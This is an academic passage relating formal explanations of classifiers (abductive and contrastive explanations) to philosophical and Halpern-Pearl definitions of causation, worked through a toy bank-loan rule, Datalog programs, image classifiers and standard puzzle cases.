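Liu and Lorini argue that explanations of classifiers give this support. They draw on the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for whom a causal explanation relies on a generalization that relates the outcome to the factors cited. The generalization need not be a law, but it must be *invariant under intervention*, meaning that it still holds when someone changes the values of those factors. It then shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors had been different.

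According to Liu and Lorini, current classifier explanations rest on the same idea. Alice's AXp is that she is female and owns no property. As long as both stay fixed, no change to her job or address will get her the loan, so the decision is invariant under interventions on everything the AXp leaves out. Her sex alone is a CXp because the decision is not invariant under interventions on it: changing only her sex would get her the loan.

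Liu and Lorini acknowledge that they apply invariance to the decision rather than to the generalization, and they treat the difference as minor. It matters a good deal for AXps, because Woodward and Hitchcock want to know what happens when the cited factors change, whereas an AXp holds the cited features fixed and lets the others change. An AXp guarantees invariance under changes in background conditions, which, as Liu and Lorini note, Woodward and Hitchcock also discuss but consider less central to causal explanation.

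The classifier as a whole easily passes Woodward and Hitchcock's test, because f computes the class the same way for any input and so gives the result of every possible change to the features. A single AXp gives only some of these results. From {E, P} the man can infer that he would also have got the loan as a woman. He cannot infer that he would have been refused without his job but accepted without his house. If the bank tells him it accepted him "because you have a job and own property", he may well conclude that he needed both.

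The full list of AXps is much more informative, because by duality it determines the CXps and so the minimal changes that would have reversed the decision. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) applies the same duality in an algorithm that checks candidate rules by using an existing counterfactual program, instead of a solver, to search for an exception.

A CXp supports the claim that if all its features had been different, the class would have been different. In David Lewis's account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds in which A is true. Liu and Lorini adapt this to classifiers by counting an input as closer if it differs from the instance in fewer features, and they prove that the counterfactual is then true for every CXp. The counterfactual can also be true for a set of features that is not a CXp.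 For example, Alice would have got the loan if she had been a man with a house, but {M, P} is not a CXp of her rejection, because either change alone would have been enough. For a single feature, "but for this, the class would have been different" is true exactly when that feature by itself is a CXp.

### General claims: INUS and SUIN conditions

"Being male can get you a loan at this bank" is a claim about the bank, while "He got the loan because he is male" is a claim about one decision and can be false even if the first is true. General claims depend on the prime implicants of f, and claims about one decision depend on that decision's AXps.

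A literal is at least an INUS condition of acceptance if it occurs in some prime implicant of f. It is an INUS condition in the strict sense if that prime implicant also contains other literals, so the literal alone is not sufficient, and f has another prime implicant, so the combination is not necessary. Mackie had to assume that some condition is both necessary and sufficient for the effect. This assumption is unnecessary for a classifier, because f is equivalent to the disjunction of its prime implicants.

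*Nonparametric causal discovery with applications to cancer bioinformatics* (2023) repeats the common objection that Mackie's theory cannot tell causal regularities from spurious ones. In a table of observed cases, a factor with no influence may appear in a minimal combination only because it accompanies a factor that has some. The objection has less force for classifiers, because one can run f on every combination of feature values, including those that no applicant has ever had, and so separate features that always occur together in the bank's records.

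SUIN conditions are defined using prime implicates, the duals of prime implicants. A *clause* is a disjunction of literals, and it is an *implicate* of f if every input that f accepts satisfies it. An implicate is prime if removing any literal leaves a clause that is not an implicate. *Generalising unit-refutation completeness and SLUR via nested input resolution* (2012) gives this definition and notes that a Boolean function is equivalent to the conjunction of its prime implicates. The bank's rule has two prime implicates, E and M ∨ P. A literal is a SUIN condition of acceptance if it occurs with other literals in a prime implicate and f has at least one other prime implicate.

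M satisfies both definitions. It appears with E in the prime implicant E ∧ M, and f has another prime implicant, E ∧ P. It also appears with P in the prime implicate M ∨ P, and f has another prime implicate, E.

This holds beyond the example. A literal x occurs in some prime implicant of f exactly when it occurs in some prime implicate, because both conditions are equivalent to there being two inputs that differ only in x, where f accepts only the input with x.

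To see this for prime implicants, suppose that x belongs to one. Without x, the remaining literals are no longer an implicant, so f rejects some input that satisfies them. That input must lack x, and adding x makes f accept it. Conversely, if two inputs differ only in x and f accepts only the one with x, some prime implicant is true of the accepted input. It must contain x, or it would be true of the rejected input too. Similarly, if x belongs to a prime implicate, f accepts some input on which all the other literals are false. That input must have x, and removing x makes f reject it. Conversely, for any such pair, some prime implicate is false of the rejected input and true of the accepted one, so it must contain x. Baumgartner and Ambühl use the same kind of pair as evidence that a factor makes a difference.

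A literal that makes a difference is therefore usually INUS and SUIN at once. The exceptions are literals that are necessary or sufficient alone:

| Literal | Outcome | Prime implicants with it | Prime implicates with it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | accept | E ∧ M, E ∧ P | E | INUS, and necessary |
| M | accept | E ∧ M | M ∨ P | INUS and SUIN |
| P | accept | E ∧ P | M ∨ P | INUS and SUIN |
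| ¬E | reject | ¬E | ¬E ∨ ¬M, ¬E ∨ ¬P | SUIN, and sufficient |
| ¬M | reject | ¬M ∧ ¬P | ¬E ∨ ¬M | INUS and SUIN |
| ¬P | reject | ¬M ∧ ¬P | ¬E ∨ ¬P | INUS and SUIN |

These definitions allow every prime implicant, but Zhang and Zhang (2025) argue in *A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities* that Boolean theories of causation need a stricter condition.

### Claims about one decision

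When f accepts an applicant, a prime implicant of f is an AXp if all its literals are true of the applicant. The CXps are the minimal sets left after removing the false literals from each prime implicate. Reversing every literal in such a set makes the original clause false, so f must reject. Conversely, any set of changes that makes f reject must make some prime implicate false, and so must reverse all of that clause's true literals. For a rejection, the same holds with the prime implicates of ¬f.

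For an employed man who rents, P is false, so dropping it from M ∨ P leaves M, and {M} is a contrastive explanation (CXp). Being male was one of two ways to meet a necessary condition for the loan, and he didn't meet it the other way, so the loan depended on his sex. For the man who owns a house, both literals are true, so M ∨ P gives the CXp {M, P}.

The main causal notions for one decision then correspond to simple facts about its AXps and CXps:

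| Feature j is | In terms of AXps | In terms of CXps |
|---|---|---|
| a sufficient cause | {j} is an AXp | j is in every CXp |
| a but-for cause | j is in every AXp | {j} is a CXp |
| a NESS cause | j is in some AXp | j is in some CXp |
| a cause by Mackie's four requirements | j is in every AXp | {j} is a CXp |

The table assumes that f is not constant. If a bank accepted everyone, the empty set would be the only AXp and no feature would cause the decision. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) excludes constant classifiers.

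"Sufficient reason" normally means a whole AXp, whereas a sufficient cause is a single feature that is an AXp on its own. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead uses "sufficient reason" for feature values whose presence would lead to a different decision. In that sense, having a job and owning property would be a sufficient reason against Alice's rejection. In the usual sense, the sufficient reason for her rejection is that she is neither male nor an owner.

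**But-for causes.** The equivalence in the table follows from the duality between AXps and CXps. The CXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the AXps, meaning the minimal sets that share a feature with every AXp. If {j} is a CXp, it shares a feature with every AXp, so j is in every AXp. Conversely, if j is in every AXp, then {j} is a hitting set. It is minimal because the empty set shares nothing with any AXp, so {j} is a CXp.

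The proof needs at least one AXp to exist. Darwiche and Hirth explain that one always does because f is equivalent to the disjunction of its prime implicants, so any input that f accepts must satisfy at least one of them. The same holds for ¬f and the inputs that f rejects. Liu and Lorini show that this can fail with infinitely many features. For example, if a classifier accepts an input with every feature but rejects any input that lacks exactly one, no finite list of features can guarantee acceptance.

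An instance in *ExplAIner* can be used to check this. It has four features, all with the value 1. If the features are numbered 1 to 4, its AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Only feature 1 is in both, so it should be the only but-for cause. The minimal hitting sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and {1} is the only one with a single member, as expected.

A CXp for a many-valued feature such as income shows only that *some* other value would change the class, so a but-for claim about income is incomplete without a specific alternative income.

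**NESS causes.** A feature j passes the NESS test exactly when some AXp contains it. An AXp that contains j guarantees the class and no longer does so without j, which is what the test requires. Conversely, if any set S guarantees the class but no longer does so without j, then S contains an AXp, even if S is not minimal in its other members. That AXp must contain j, because otherwise S would still guarantee the class without j.

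*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that Wright calls the necessity in his test *weak*, because a factor only has to be necessary for the sufficiency of some set, whatever other sufficient sets exist. He calls the necessity in the but-for test *strong*. For a classifier, weak necessity means being in some AXp, and strong necessity means being in all of them.

**Mackie's requirements.** j meets the first three of Mackie's four requirements if it belongs to a prime implicant for the class that is wholly true of the applicant. This is the same as being in some AXp, so the first three requirements alone give the NESS causes. The fourth requires that there be no rival combinations without j, so all four hold exactly when j is in every AXp. Mackie's causes are therefore the but-for causes.

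The hardest part is normally establishing that no other sufficient combination was present. *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations for Decision Making* (2013) applies Mackie's theory to cases such as a failed product launch, and it treats a causal claim as a judgment of probable cause if the analyst cannot rule out every other such combination. For a classifier f with yes-or-no features, the equivalence reduces this search to a single test, which consists of changing the feature, leaving everything else the same, and running f again.

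### Where the tests disagree

The verdicts for three of the bank's applicants are as follows (for the rejected ones, each letter stands for lacking the feature):

| Applicant | AXps | Sufficient causes | But-for causes | Mackie's causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a job and a house | {E, M}, {E, P} | none | E | E | E, M, P |
| Alice | {M, P} | none | M, P | M, P | M, P |
| Unemployed man with a house | {E} | E | E | E | E |

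For the man with the job and the house, only his job is a cause under the but-for test and Mackie's requirements. His sex and his house are also causes under the NESS test, because each is a necessary element of a combination that was present and sufficient. The job closely parallels the injury to Mackie's cricketer, because the injury was part of both routes to defeat.

For the other two applicants, the but-for test, Mackie's requirements and the NESS test all agree. They agree whenever a decision has only one AXp, because being in some AXp is then equivalent to being in every AXp. With two or more AXps, they always disagree. No AXp contains another, so each has a feature that some other lacks, and that feature is a NESS cause but not a but-for cause. The tests disagree for only two of the eight possible applicants, the one who has all three features and the one who has none.

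The choice of test can decide whether the bank seems to have discriminated. Liu and Lorini adopt a common definition on which a decision is biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased in this sense exactly when some CXp consists entirely of protected features. Suppose sex is the only protected feature. Alice's rejection is then biased, and so is the acceptance of an employed man who rents. The acceptance of the man with the house is not, because f would have accepted him if he were a woman. This definition applies the but-for test to the protected features as a group. A regulator who used the NESS test instead would count the sex of the man with the house among the causes of his acceptance, with some justification, since E ∧ M is true of him and is one of the two ways to get a loan from this bank.

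### What "sufficient" means for a classifier

The NESS test and Mackie's requirements both depend on sufficiency, which Halpern complains the NESS test does not define. In his poisoned tea example, it is unclear whether the sufficient set must include the lack of an antidote. Halpern (2008) gives his own definition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, using ideas from the Halpern-Pearl account of actual causation.

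For classifiers, the definition of a weak AXp solves the problem by counting a set of feature values as sufficient for a class if *every* input with those values gets that class. No other feature can be a forgotten antidote, because a single input where it changed the class would make the set insufficient. The classifier also fills in what Wright's "relevant causal law" left undefined, since f can serve as the law and a feature is relevant if it is in some AXp.

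The list of features also determines which events can go into a sufficient set. In Wright's pollution case, two defendants discharge 15 and 13 units, and 14 units are enough for the injury. If the features are the exact amounts, the first defendant's 15 units are an AXp by themselves. The 13 units are not in any AXp, so under this test the second defendant did not cause the injury. If the classifier instead receives yes-or-no features, one of them might record whether the first defendant discharged at least 4 units. That feature and the 13 units are sufficient together but not alone, so the second defendant did cause the injury. The test's answer therefore depends on how someone chose to describe the discharges.

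Halpern makes a similar point about causal models in general. If a model of a forest fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model, and he thinks disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model. Likewise, the bank's computer has to be running before anyone can get a loan, but no AXp will include this condition because it is not a feature.

Another choice is which inputs "every input" covers. Gorji and Rubin want to leave out inputs that cannot occur, such as a patient on two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. If κ is the formula satisfied by exactly the possible inputs, they take the reasons for accepting an applicant from the prime implicants of κ → f instead of those of f. Every impossible input then counts as accepted, so it cannot prevent a combination from being sufficient. They prove that each reason obtained from f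 either remains a reason or contains a shorter new one.

Constraints on the inputs can change which features count as causes. Suppose that the bank's website lets only people with jobs apply, so that κ is E. Then κ → f is equivalent to ¬E ∨ M ∨ P, whose prime implicants are ¬E, M and P. The man with the job and the house now has the AXps {M} and {P}. Without this constraint, his job was the only but-for cause, and neither his sex nor his house was sufficient alone. Now his job is not a cause by any of the tests, and his sex and his house are each sufficient, although neither f nor the applicant has changed. Mackie would say that the causal field has changed to people with jobs, and having a job cannot explain why the bank accepted some of them and not others.

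*Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (2026) handles impossible inputs in the same way for software with optional features, and calls the resulting combinations "feature causes". Its example is an email program that can encrypt messages with Caesar, AES or RSA. The effect occurs in every valid configuration that uses AES or RSA. AES alone is a feature cause, as is RSA alone, and so is encryption without Caesar. AES is sufficient only because the program allows one method at a time, and only with encryption switched on. If invalid configurations also counted, such as AES with encryption switched off, AES might no longer guarantee the effect.

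## Do these definitions agree with causation in structural models?

Mackie's account and the NESS test start from sufficient conditions. Computer scientists more often use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causes*, the causes of one particular event. It starts from equations that show how variables depend on each other, and defines causes by what would happen if someone changed some of the variables. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) lists original, updated and modified versions of the definition. For a classifier with yes-or-no features, the updated and modified versions pick out exactly the features that occur in some AXp, which are also the NESS causes. The original version sometimes adds others.

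### A classifier as a causal model

A structural causal model has *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A *context* is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no cycles, the context determines the values of the endogenous variables. An *intervention* replaces the equation of one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

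A structural model of the bank's classifier needs only one layer of inputs and one output. E, M and P each copy their value from an exogenous variable, and the output is O = E ∧ (M ∨ P). A context is then an applicant. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses the same kind of model for neural networks, with one input variable for each pixel.

In this model the features do not influence each other, so someone who loses his job keeps his house. This is accurate for the bank's program, which reads three fields from a form, because anyone can edit one field without changing the others. But it may be wrong about the applicant. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) defend the independence assumption for images on similar grounds in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They argue that a network classifies data, not the scene the data depict, and that covering part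 of a photograph doesn't change the other pixels. They accept that independence may fail for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then classify from those.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that only endogenous variables can be actual causes. If a bank declared sex exogenous, it would therefore never find sex among the causes of a rejection.

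### The modified definition

Halpern published the modified version in 2015. Let X be a set of endogenous variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual context.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that φ would be false if someone set X to x′ and held W at its actual values.
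- AC3: No strict subset of X satisfies AC2.

In symbols, AC2 requires

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the model, u the context and w the actual values of W. If W is empty, this is the but-for test applied to X as a group. W is useful in models with intermediate variables. Halpern and Pass give the example of a loan decision that depends on gender in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks men and women are. Holding the lender's opinion fixed isolates the effect that runs through salary.

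An actual cause can contain several variables. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause, and suggests that people usually mean such a part when they say "a cause".

### Why the causes are the contrastive explanations

W makes no difference in the one-layer model. Features outside X keep their actual values when X changes, so holding them fixed has no effect. W cannot include the output, because holding the output fixed would keep φ true. AC2 therefore requires that some change to the features in X alone changes the class. This is the definition of a weak CXp, and AC3 adds minimality, so the actual causes of a decision are exactly its CXps. Kelly and Chockler also prove this in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*.

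For the man with the job and the house, acceptance thus has two actual causes, {E} and {M, P}. A feature is in some CXp exactly when it is in some AXp, so it is part of an actual cause exactly when it is in some AXp. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes the feature membership problem, which is to decide whether a given feature, such as a sensitive one, occurs in at least one explanation of a decision. By this equivalence, a regulator who solves the problem for sex also learns whether sex was part of an actual cause.

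The one-layer model makes some causal questions easier to answer. Checking whether a single yes-or-no feature is by itself an actual cause takes one more run of the classifier. Chockler and colleagues note that the same question is NP-complete in general causal models, so no efficient method is known for it.

For features with more than two values, the equivalence depends on the wording of AC3. Chockler and Halpern's wording rules out a set of features only if a smaller part of it would change the outcome with *the same* new values x′. Suppose a lender accepts anyone without debts, rejects anyone with heavy debts, and accepts people with moderate debts only if they have a guarantor. An applicant has a guarantor and no debts. Her lack of debts is the only AXp, because it guarantees acceptance, and the only CXp, because heavy debts would have got her rejected. Taking away her guarantor and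 giving her moderate debts would also get her rejected, but neither change would do so alone. In Chockler and Halpern's wording the pair is therefore an actual cause, and the guarantor is part of it. In Halpern and Pass's wording the pair is not a cause, because changing only her debts, from none to heavy, would have changed the outcome. Kelly and Chockler use the wording with the same new values, so their lemma is guaranteed only for yes-or-no features.

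### The two earlier versions

The original version dates from 2001 and the updated one from 2005. Both allow W to take values that it did not actually have. In the one-layer model, the original version counts a single feature j as a cause if one can choose other features W and new values w′ for them such that

(a) with W set to w′, changing j changes the class, and

(b) with W set to w′ and j left alone, the class stays the same.

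The full definition also requires (b) to hold when any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values, but here they already have those values. The updated version strengthens (b) by requiring the class to stay the same when *any subset* of W takes its values from w′ and the rest of W keeps its actual values. A single feature always satisfies minimality, because (b) ensures that the changes to W alone do not change the class.

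For yes-or-no features, the single-feature causes in the updated version are exactly the features in some AXp. The proof below works from the definitions and does not follow a published proof. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) uses something close to this result as a definition. It calls a feature value an actual explanation if it belongs to a minimal set of values whose change alters the label.

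Suppose first that j is in an AXp S. Without j, the rest of S no longer guarantees the class, so some input y agrees with the applicant on the rest of S but has a different class. Since S guarantees the class, y must differ from the applicant on j. Let W be all the features outside S, and give them their values in y. Changing j to its value in y then produces y, so (a) holds. If j keeps its actual value, all of S does too, so the class stays the same whatever values the features in W take. The stronger form of (b) therefore also holds.

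Now suppose that j is a cause in the updated version, with some W and w′. Changing W to w′ and changing j as well then changes the class. If we undo as many of these changes as possible while the class still differs, the change to j must remain, because under the stronger (b) changes to W alone never alter the class. Each yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so no smaller set of the remaining features could change the class, and the remaining features form a CXp. By duality, j is in some AXp.

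Only the second half needs yes-or-no features. Choosing the debts as W and "moderate" as w′ shows that the guarantor is a cause in the updated version, although no AXp contains her.

### The loader

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl published an example that separates the original version from the other two. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C shoots a gun of his own. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Writing D for the death,

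D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

The only AXp is {C}, but in the original version A's loading is also a cause. Let W contain B and C, and suppose that B had shot and C had not. Then the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A doesn't, which satisfies (a) and (b). The updated version also requires the prisoner to die if A loads the gun, C doesn't shoot and B behaves as he actually did. The prisoner survives in that case, so the stronger (b) fails. No other choice of W makes A's loading a cause, since it matters only if B shoots and C doesn't. In the modified version, {C} is the only cause.

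The same problem arises when the bank considers an unemployed woman who owns a house. The bank rejects her because she has no job, and {E} is the only AXp. The original version also counts her sex as a cause, because the bank would have rejected an employed woman without a house but accepted an employed man without one. A regulator who used that version would find that her sex contributed to the rejection, even though the bank would also have rejected any unemployed man.

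Conditions (a) and (b) in the original version require two inputs that differ only in j, where the one with j's actual value has the actual class and the other doesn't. As with INUS conditions, such a pair exists exactly when j's actual value occurs in some prime implicant for the class. The rest of that prime implicant may be false of the applicant, as A ∧ B is false of the shooting. For yes-or-no features, the versions therefore line up with Mackie's four requirements:

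| Test | Where j's actual value must occur | Mackie's requirements | Causes of the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | some prime implicant for the class | first two | A, C |
| Updated version, or part of a cause in the modified version | some AXp | first three | C |
| But-for test | every AXp | all four | C |

### Rules with negation

Thapa and Staab (2026) use what amounts to the original version in *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog*, which studies programs of if-then rules that derive conclusions from stored facts. Datalog is a language for such rules, and in its stratified form a rule can depend on the absence of a fact, provided that no conclusion depends on its own absence. Their example program approves people who are eligible and not blocked. A person is blocked if they have a violation, or if they are high-risk and have not been reviewed. Once someone has chosen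 which facts can change, the program is a Boolean classifier whose features are the presence or absence of those facts.

Thapa and Staab call a fact (or its absence) an actual cause if one can change some other facts without altering the outcome, and then reverse the outcome by changing this one. These two requirements are conditions (a) and (b) of the original version. Suppose the database records only that a person is high-risk, so the program doesn't approve her. Her missing eligibility is a cause because adding a review still leaves her unapproved, but then adding eligibility gets her approved.

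Their main theorem uses the prime implicants for both outcomes, which they call *prime truth conditions* and *prime falsity conditions*. In the example these are:

- Approval: eligible, no violation and not high-risk; or eligible, no violation and reviewed.
- No approval: not eligible; or a violation; or high-risk and not reviewed.

A fact's actual state is a cause exactly when it occurs in some prime condition for the observed outcome. The theorem also gives the smallest number of other facts that have to change first. Finding this number involves pairing a prime condition for the observed outcome with one for the opposite outcome. The two must disagree about the fact in question and agree on any other fact they share. For example, "not eligible" can be paired with "eligible, no violation and reviewed". The high-risk person has no violation but lacks a review, so changing one other fact,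 the review, is enough.

Many accounts of database queries keep only the *minimal supports*, the smallest sets of facts from which the program derives the answer. If the rules have no negation, this loses no information, because the supports are the prime truth conditions and their minimal hitting sets give the falsity conditions. With negation, supports omit the facts that must be absent. For example, the rules "accept if P and not Q" and "accept if P" both have the single support {P}. But when P is present and Q is absent, the absence of Q is a but-for cause of acceptance under the first rule and irrelevant under the second.

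Thapa and Staab prove a stronger result: two programs can have the same minimal supports and the same minimal sets of changes that would reverse the observed outcome, but different causes for that outcome. One of their programs succeeds if P is present and Q and R are either both present or both absent. The other succeeds whenever P is present. In an empty database both fail, and adding P is the only minimal change that would make either succeed. Thapa and Staab still count the absence of Q as a cause in the first program, because if P and R are added, the program fails until Q is added too.

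This stronger result depends on which version of the definition one accepts. The minimal sets of changes are the CXps, and for yes-or-no features these fully determine the causes under the updated and modified versions. Under either of these versions, the absence of P is the only cause in both programs. Supports leave out information about absent facts, and the rule with "not Q" shows that this is a problem under any version.

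The original version can also count an absence as a cause when it would matter only after many other changes. Thapa and Staab construct a family of cases in which adding a single fact would reverse the outcome, but n other absences also count as causes, even though each makes a difference only after n other changes. With n = 100, a rejected applicant could be told about a missing fact that would matter only if a hundred other things were different. That seems to me a good reason to prefer the later versions for classifiers.

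### Explanations depend on the listener

Halpern separates causes from explanations. Causes depend on the model and on what happened, while an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) puts the idea simply: an explanation is a fact that would be a cause if it were true, but that the listener does not yet know. Let K be the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. In the definition that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if

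- EX1: in every context in K where X = x and φ are true, some member of X is part of an actual cause of φ, and setting X to x would make φ true in every context in K;
- EX2: no strict subset of X satisfies EX1; and
- EX3: X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

If the listener knows nothing about an applicant, K contains all eight possible applicants. The combinations of features that explain an acceptance are then E ∧ M and E ∧ P, the prime implicants of f. EX3 doesn't require an explanation to be true of the actual applicant, so E ∧ M is a possible explanation even if the applicant turns out to be a woman. Kelly and Chockler restrict explanations to the instance's own values and prove that, under this restriction, the explanations relative to all contexts are the instance's AXps.

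Suppose the listener knows that the applicant has a job. Then K contains only employed people, and M and P are each an explanation on their own. A loan officer can just say "he owns a house". Gorji and Rubin's constraints gave the same two sets when the website admitted only people with jobs, but in that case having a job stopped being a cause. Here it is still a but-for cause of the acceptance, and the loan officer leaves it out only because the listener already knows it.

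Leaving out facts that the listener would have to infer is riskier. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) discusses a forest fire that could be started by lightning, or by a dropped match together with spilt benzine. The formula has the same form as the loader's. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine too. Under Halpern's definition, the dropped match alone is an explanation. The philosopher Borner objects that this assumes a listener who draws every logical consequence of what he knows, and proposes a definition that cites the match and the benzine together. An AXp avoids this gap because it lists everything needed for the guarantee, but it may repeat much that the listener already knows.

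The choice of K can also keep an explanation from being trivial. Chockler and Halpern consider a classifier that reports "no tumour" on a brain scan. Tumours are rare, so almost any single pixel would qualify as an explanation if explanations only had to hold with high probability. They suggest using the probabilities for patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, or limiting K to scans that vary only in the most suspicious regions. An explanation then has to rule out a tumour in the places a radiologist would check.

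### When sufficiency is enough

EX1 requires both a causal connection and a guarantee of the outcome. Chockler and Halpern ask when one can check the guarantee alone. They call X = x a *sufficient cause* of φ if it is true, some member of it is part of an actual cause, it guarantees φ in every context, and it is minimal. Their theorem states that the causal requirement follows from the other three if

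- the features do not influence each other,
- every combination of their values can occur,
- they include everything that the outcome directly depends on, and
- at least one combination gives a different outcome.

The one-layer model meets the first three conditions by construction, and it meets the fourth unless the classifier is constant. The remaining requirements are those of an AXp, so in this model a sufficient cause and an AXp are the same. For yes-or-no features, duality implies that *every* member of an AXp is part of an actual cause, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem's.

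One of Chockler and Halpern's examples, adapted here to a bank, shows what can go wrong without independence. Suppose the bank accepts anyone who has a job or a staff pass, and that everyone with a job gets a pass and nobody else does. For an employed applicant, the pass guarantees acceptance and is trivially minimal, but it is not part of any actual cause. If he lost only the pass, he would still be accepted because of his job. The pass is not part of a larger cause either, because the job is a cause by itself. If he lost the job, he would lose the pass too and be rejected.

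The second condition often fails in practice. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant or superfluous AXps. The one-layer model also ignores these constraints, so a feature that occurs only in a superfluous AXp still counts as part of a cause.

Chockler and Halpern were partly replying to Mothilal and colleagues, who in 2021 used a stricter causal requirement: an explanation must contain an entire actual cause. Suppose three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough. If Ann and Carl vote for her, their two votes together are the actual cause, since both would have to change for her to lose. Ann's vote guarantees the win but is only part of the cause. Under the stricter requirement, only all three votes together can explain a win, even to someone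 who has no idea who voted. Likewise, a network may recognise a cat from its ears and nose alone or from its tail and hind paws alone, and under the stricter requirement an explanation would have to include every such set at once.

### Causal explanations of images

An image can easily have 50,000 pixels, far too many for exact methods. Chockler and colleagues approximate explanations with a tool called ReX. It covers parts of the image, checks whether the network's classification changes, and ranks the pixels by how much they seem to matter. It then adds pixels to a blank image, starting from the top of the ranking, until the network returns the original class. The resulting set of pixels is *sufficient* for that class but may not be quite minimal.

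A minimal sufficient set of this kind is a CXp of the *blank* image. Chockler and colleagues prove that it is an actual cause of the blank image not getting the original class. The equivalent for the bank is to start with a person who has none of the three features and find the minimal additions that would get them a loan. These are {E, M} and {E, P}, which are also the AXps of the man with the job and the house, because under f gaining a feature never turns an approval into a refusal.

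An image classifier can change its answer when pixels are added to a sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough, on a blank background, for a network to return "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to a caption, 20 according to the text) changed the answer to "adolescent newt", although the network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. The small set is therefore not an AXp, which must guarantee the class against every background. Since that includes the blank one, every AXp contains a set that is sufficient on a blank background. Kelly and Chockler state this inclusion the other way round, apparently by mistake.

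They also call a set of pixels *complete* if placing it on a blank image restores the class and removing it from the original changes the class. They tested three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) on three image collections, including about 4,000 pictures from ImageNet, and ranked pixels with the tools ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM. ReX's sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4 per cent of the image, compared with 14 per cent for LIME. Grad-CAM's sets averaged about 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,465 on Swin_t. ReX took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and MobileNet, and 16 on Swin_t.

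A set can be sufficient for the class and still account for little of the network's confidence. ResNet50 classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. It gave the same classification from the sufficient pixels alone, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and covering that set changed the classification to toilet seat. Restoring the original confidence required 82 per cent of the image, compared with an average of 53 to 59 per cent, depending on the tool.

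The size of an explanation also depends heavily on the network. Chockler and colleagues report that ReX's explanations average 3 to 5 per cent of the image, and their results for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are in or close to that range. For ViT, which has a different architecture, the averages on the four datasets run from 14 to 22 per cent. ReX still did better on ViT than the other tools they tested.

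In their experiments, Kelly and Chockler always covered pixels by setting them to zero. They therefore tested which pixels are enough for the classification against one particular background, whereas the equivalence with AXps requires the pixels to be enough against every background. Chockler and colleagues prefer the single background. They argue that explanations that must hold whatever the other pixels are would be much less intuitive, as happens when Anchors is applied to images. That may well be right for someone inspecting a photograph, but using a single background gives up the guarantee that made an AXp a sufficient cause.

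## What do these definitions say about the standard puzzle cases?

Philosophers and lawyers test definitions of causation on brief stories in which most people have a clear view of what caused what. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) argues that this method cannot by itself settle which definition is right, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them conflict. Halpern admits in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which proposed the modified definition, that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one. The stories are still useful for finding what information a definition leaves out.

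One can treat each story as a classifier. The features are the events that might have happened, the class is the outcome, and the instance is what actually happened. For yes-or-no features, the four tests give at most two different results for a story. The but-for test and Mackie's requirements both select the features that appear in every AXp, while the NESS test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition (counting parts of causes) both select the features that appear in at least one AXp.

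### Two forest fires

Lightning strikes a forest (L) and an arsonist drops a lit match (M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, f = L ∧ M. The only AXp is {L, M}, so the lightning and the match are both causes under all four tests. Most people would also call both of them causes.

If either is enough, f = L ∨ M, and the AXps are {L} and {M}. This fire has no cause under the but-for test or Mackie's requirements. The NESS test counts both L and M as causes, which Halpern considers the reasonable answer. The only CXp is {L, M}, so the modified definition gives one cause with two parts, whereas in the wet forest it gives two causes with one part each.

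The dry forest is a case of *overdetermination*. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), an overdetermining cause in standard usage is one that is not necessary for the effect, so which causes are overdetermining depends on how one defines a cause. Under the NESS test, the overdetermining features of a decision are those in some but not all of its AXps. For the bank's applicant with a job and a house, these features are his sex and his house.

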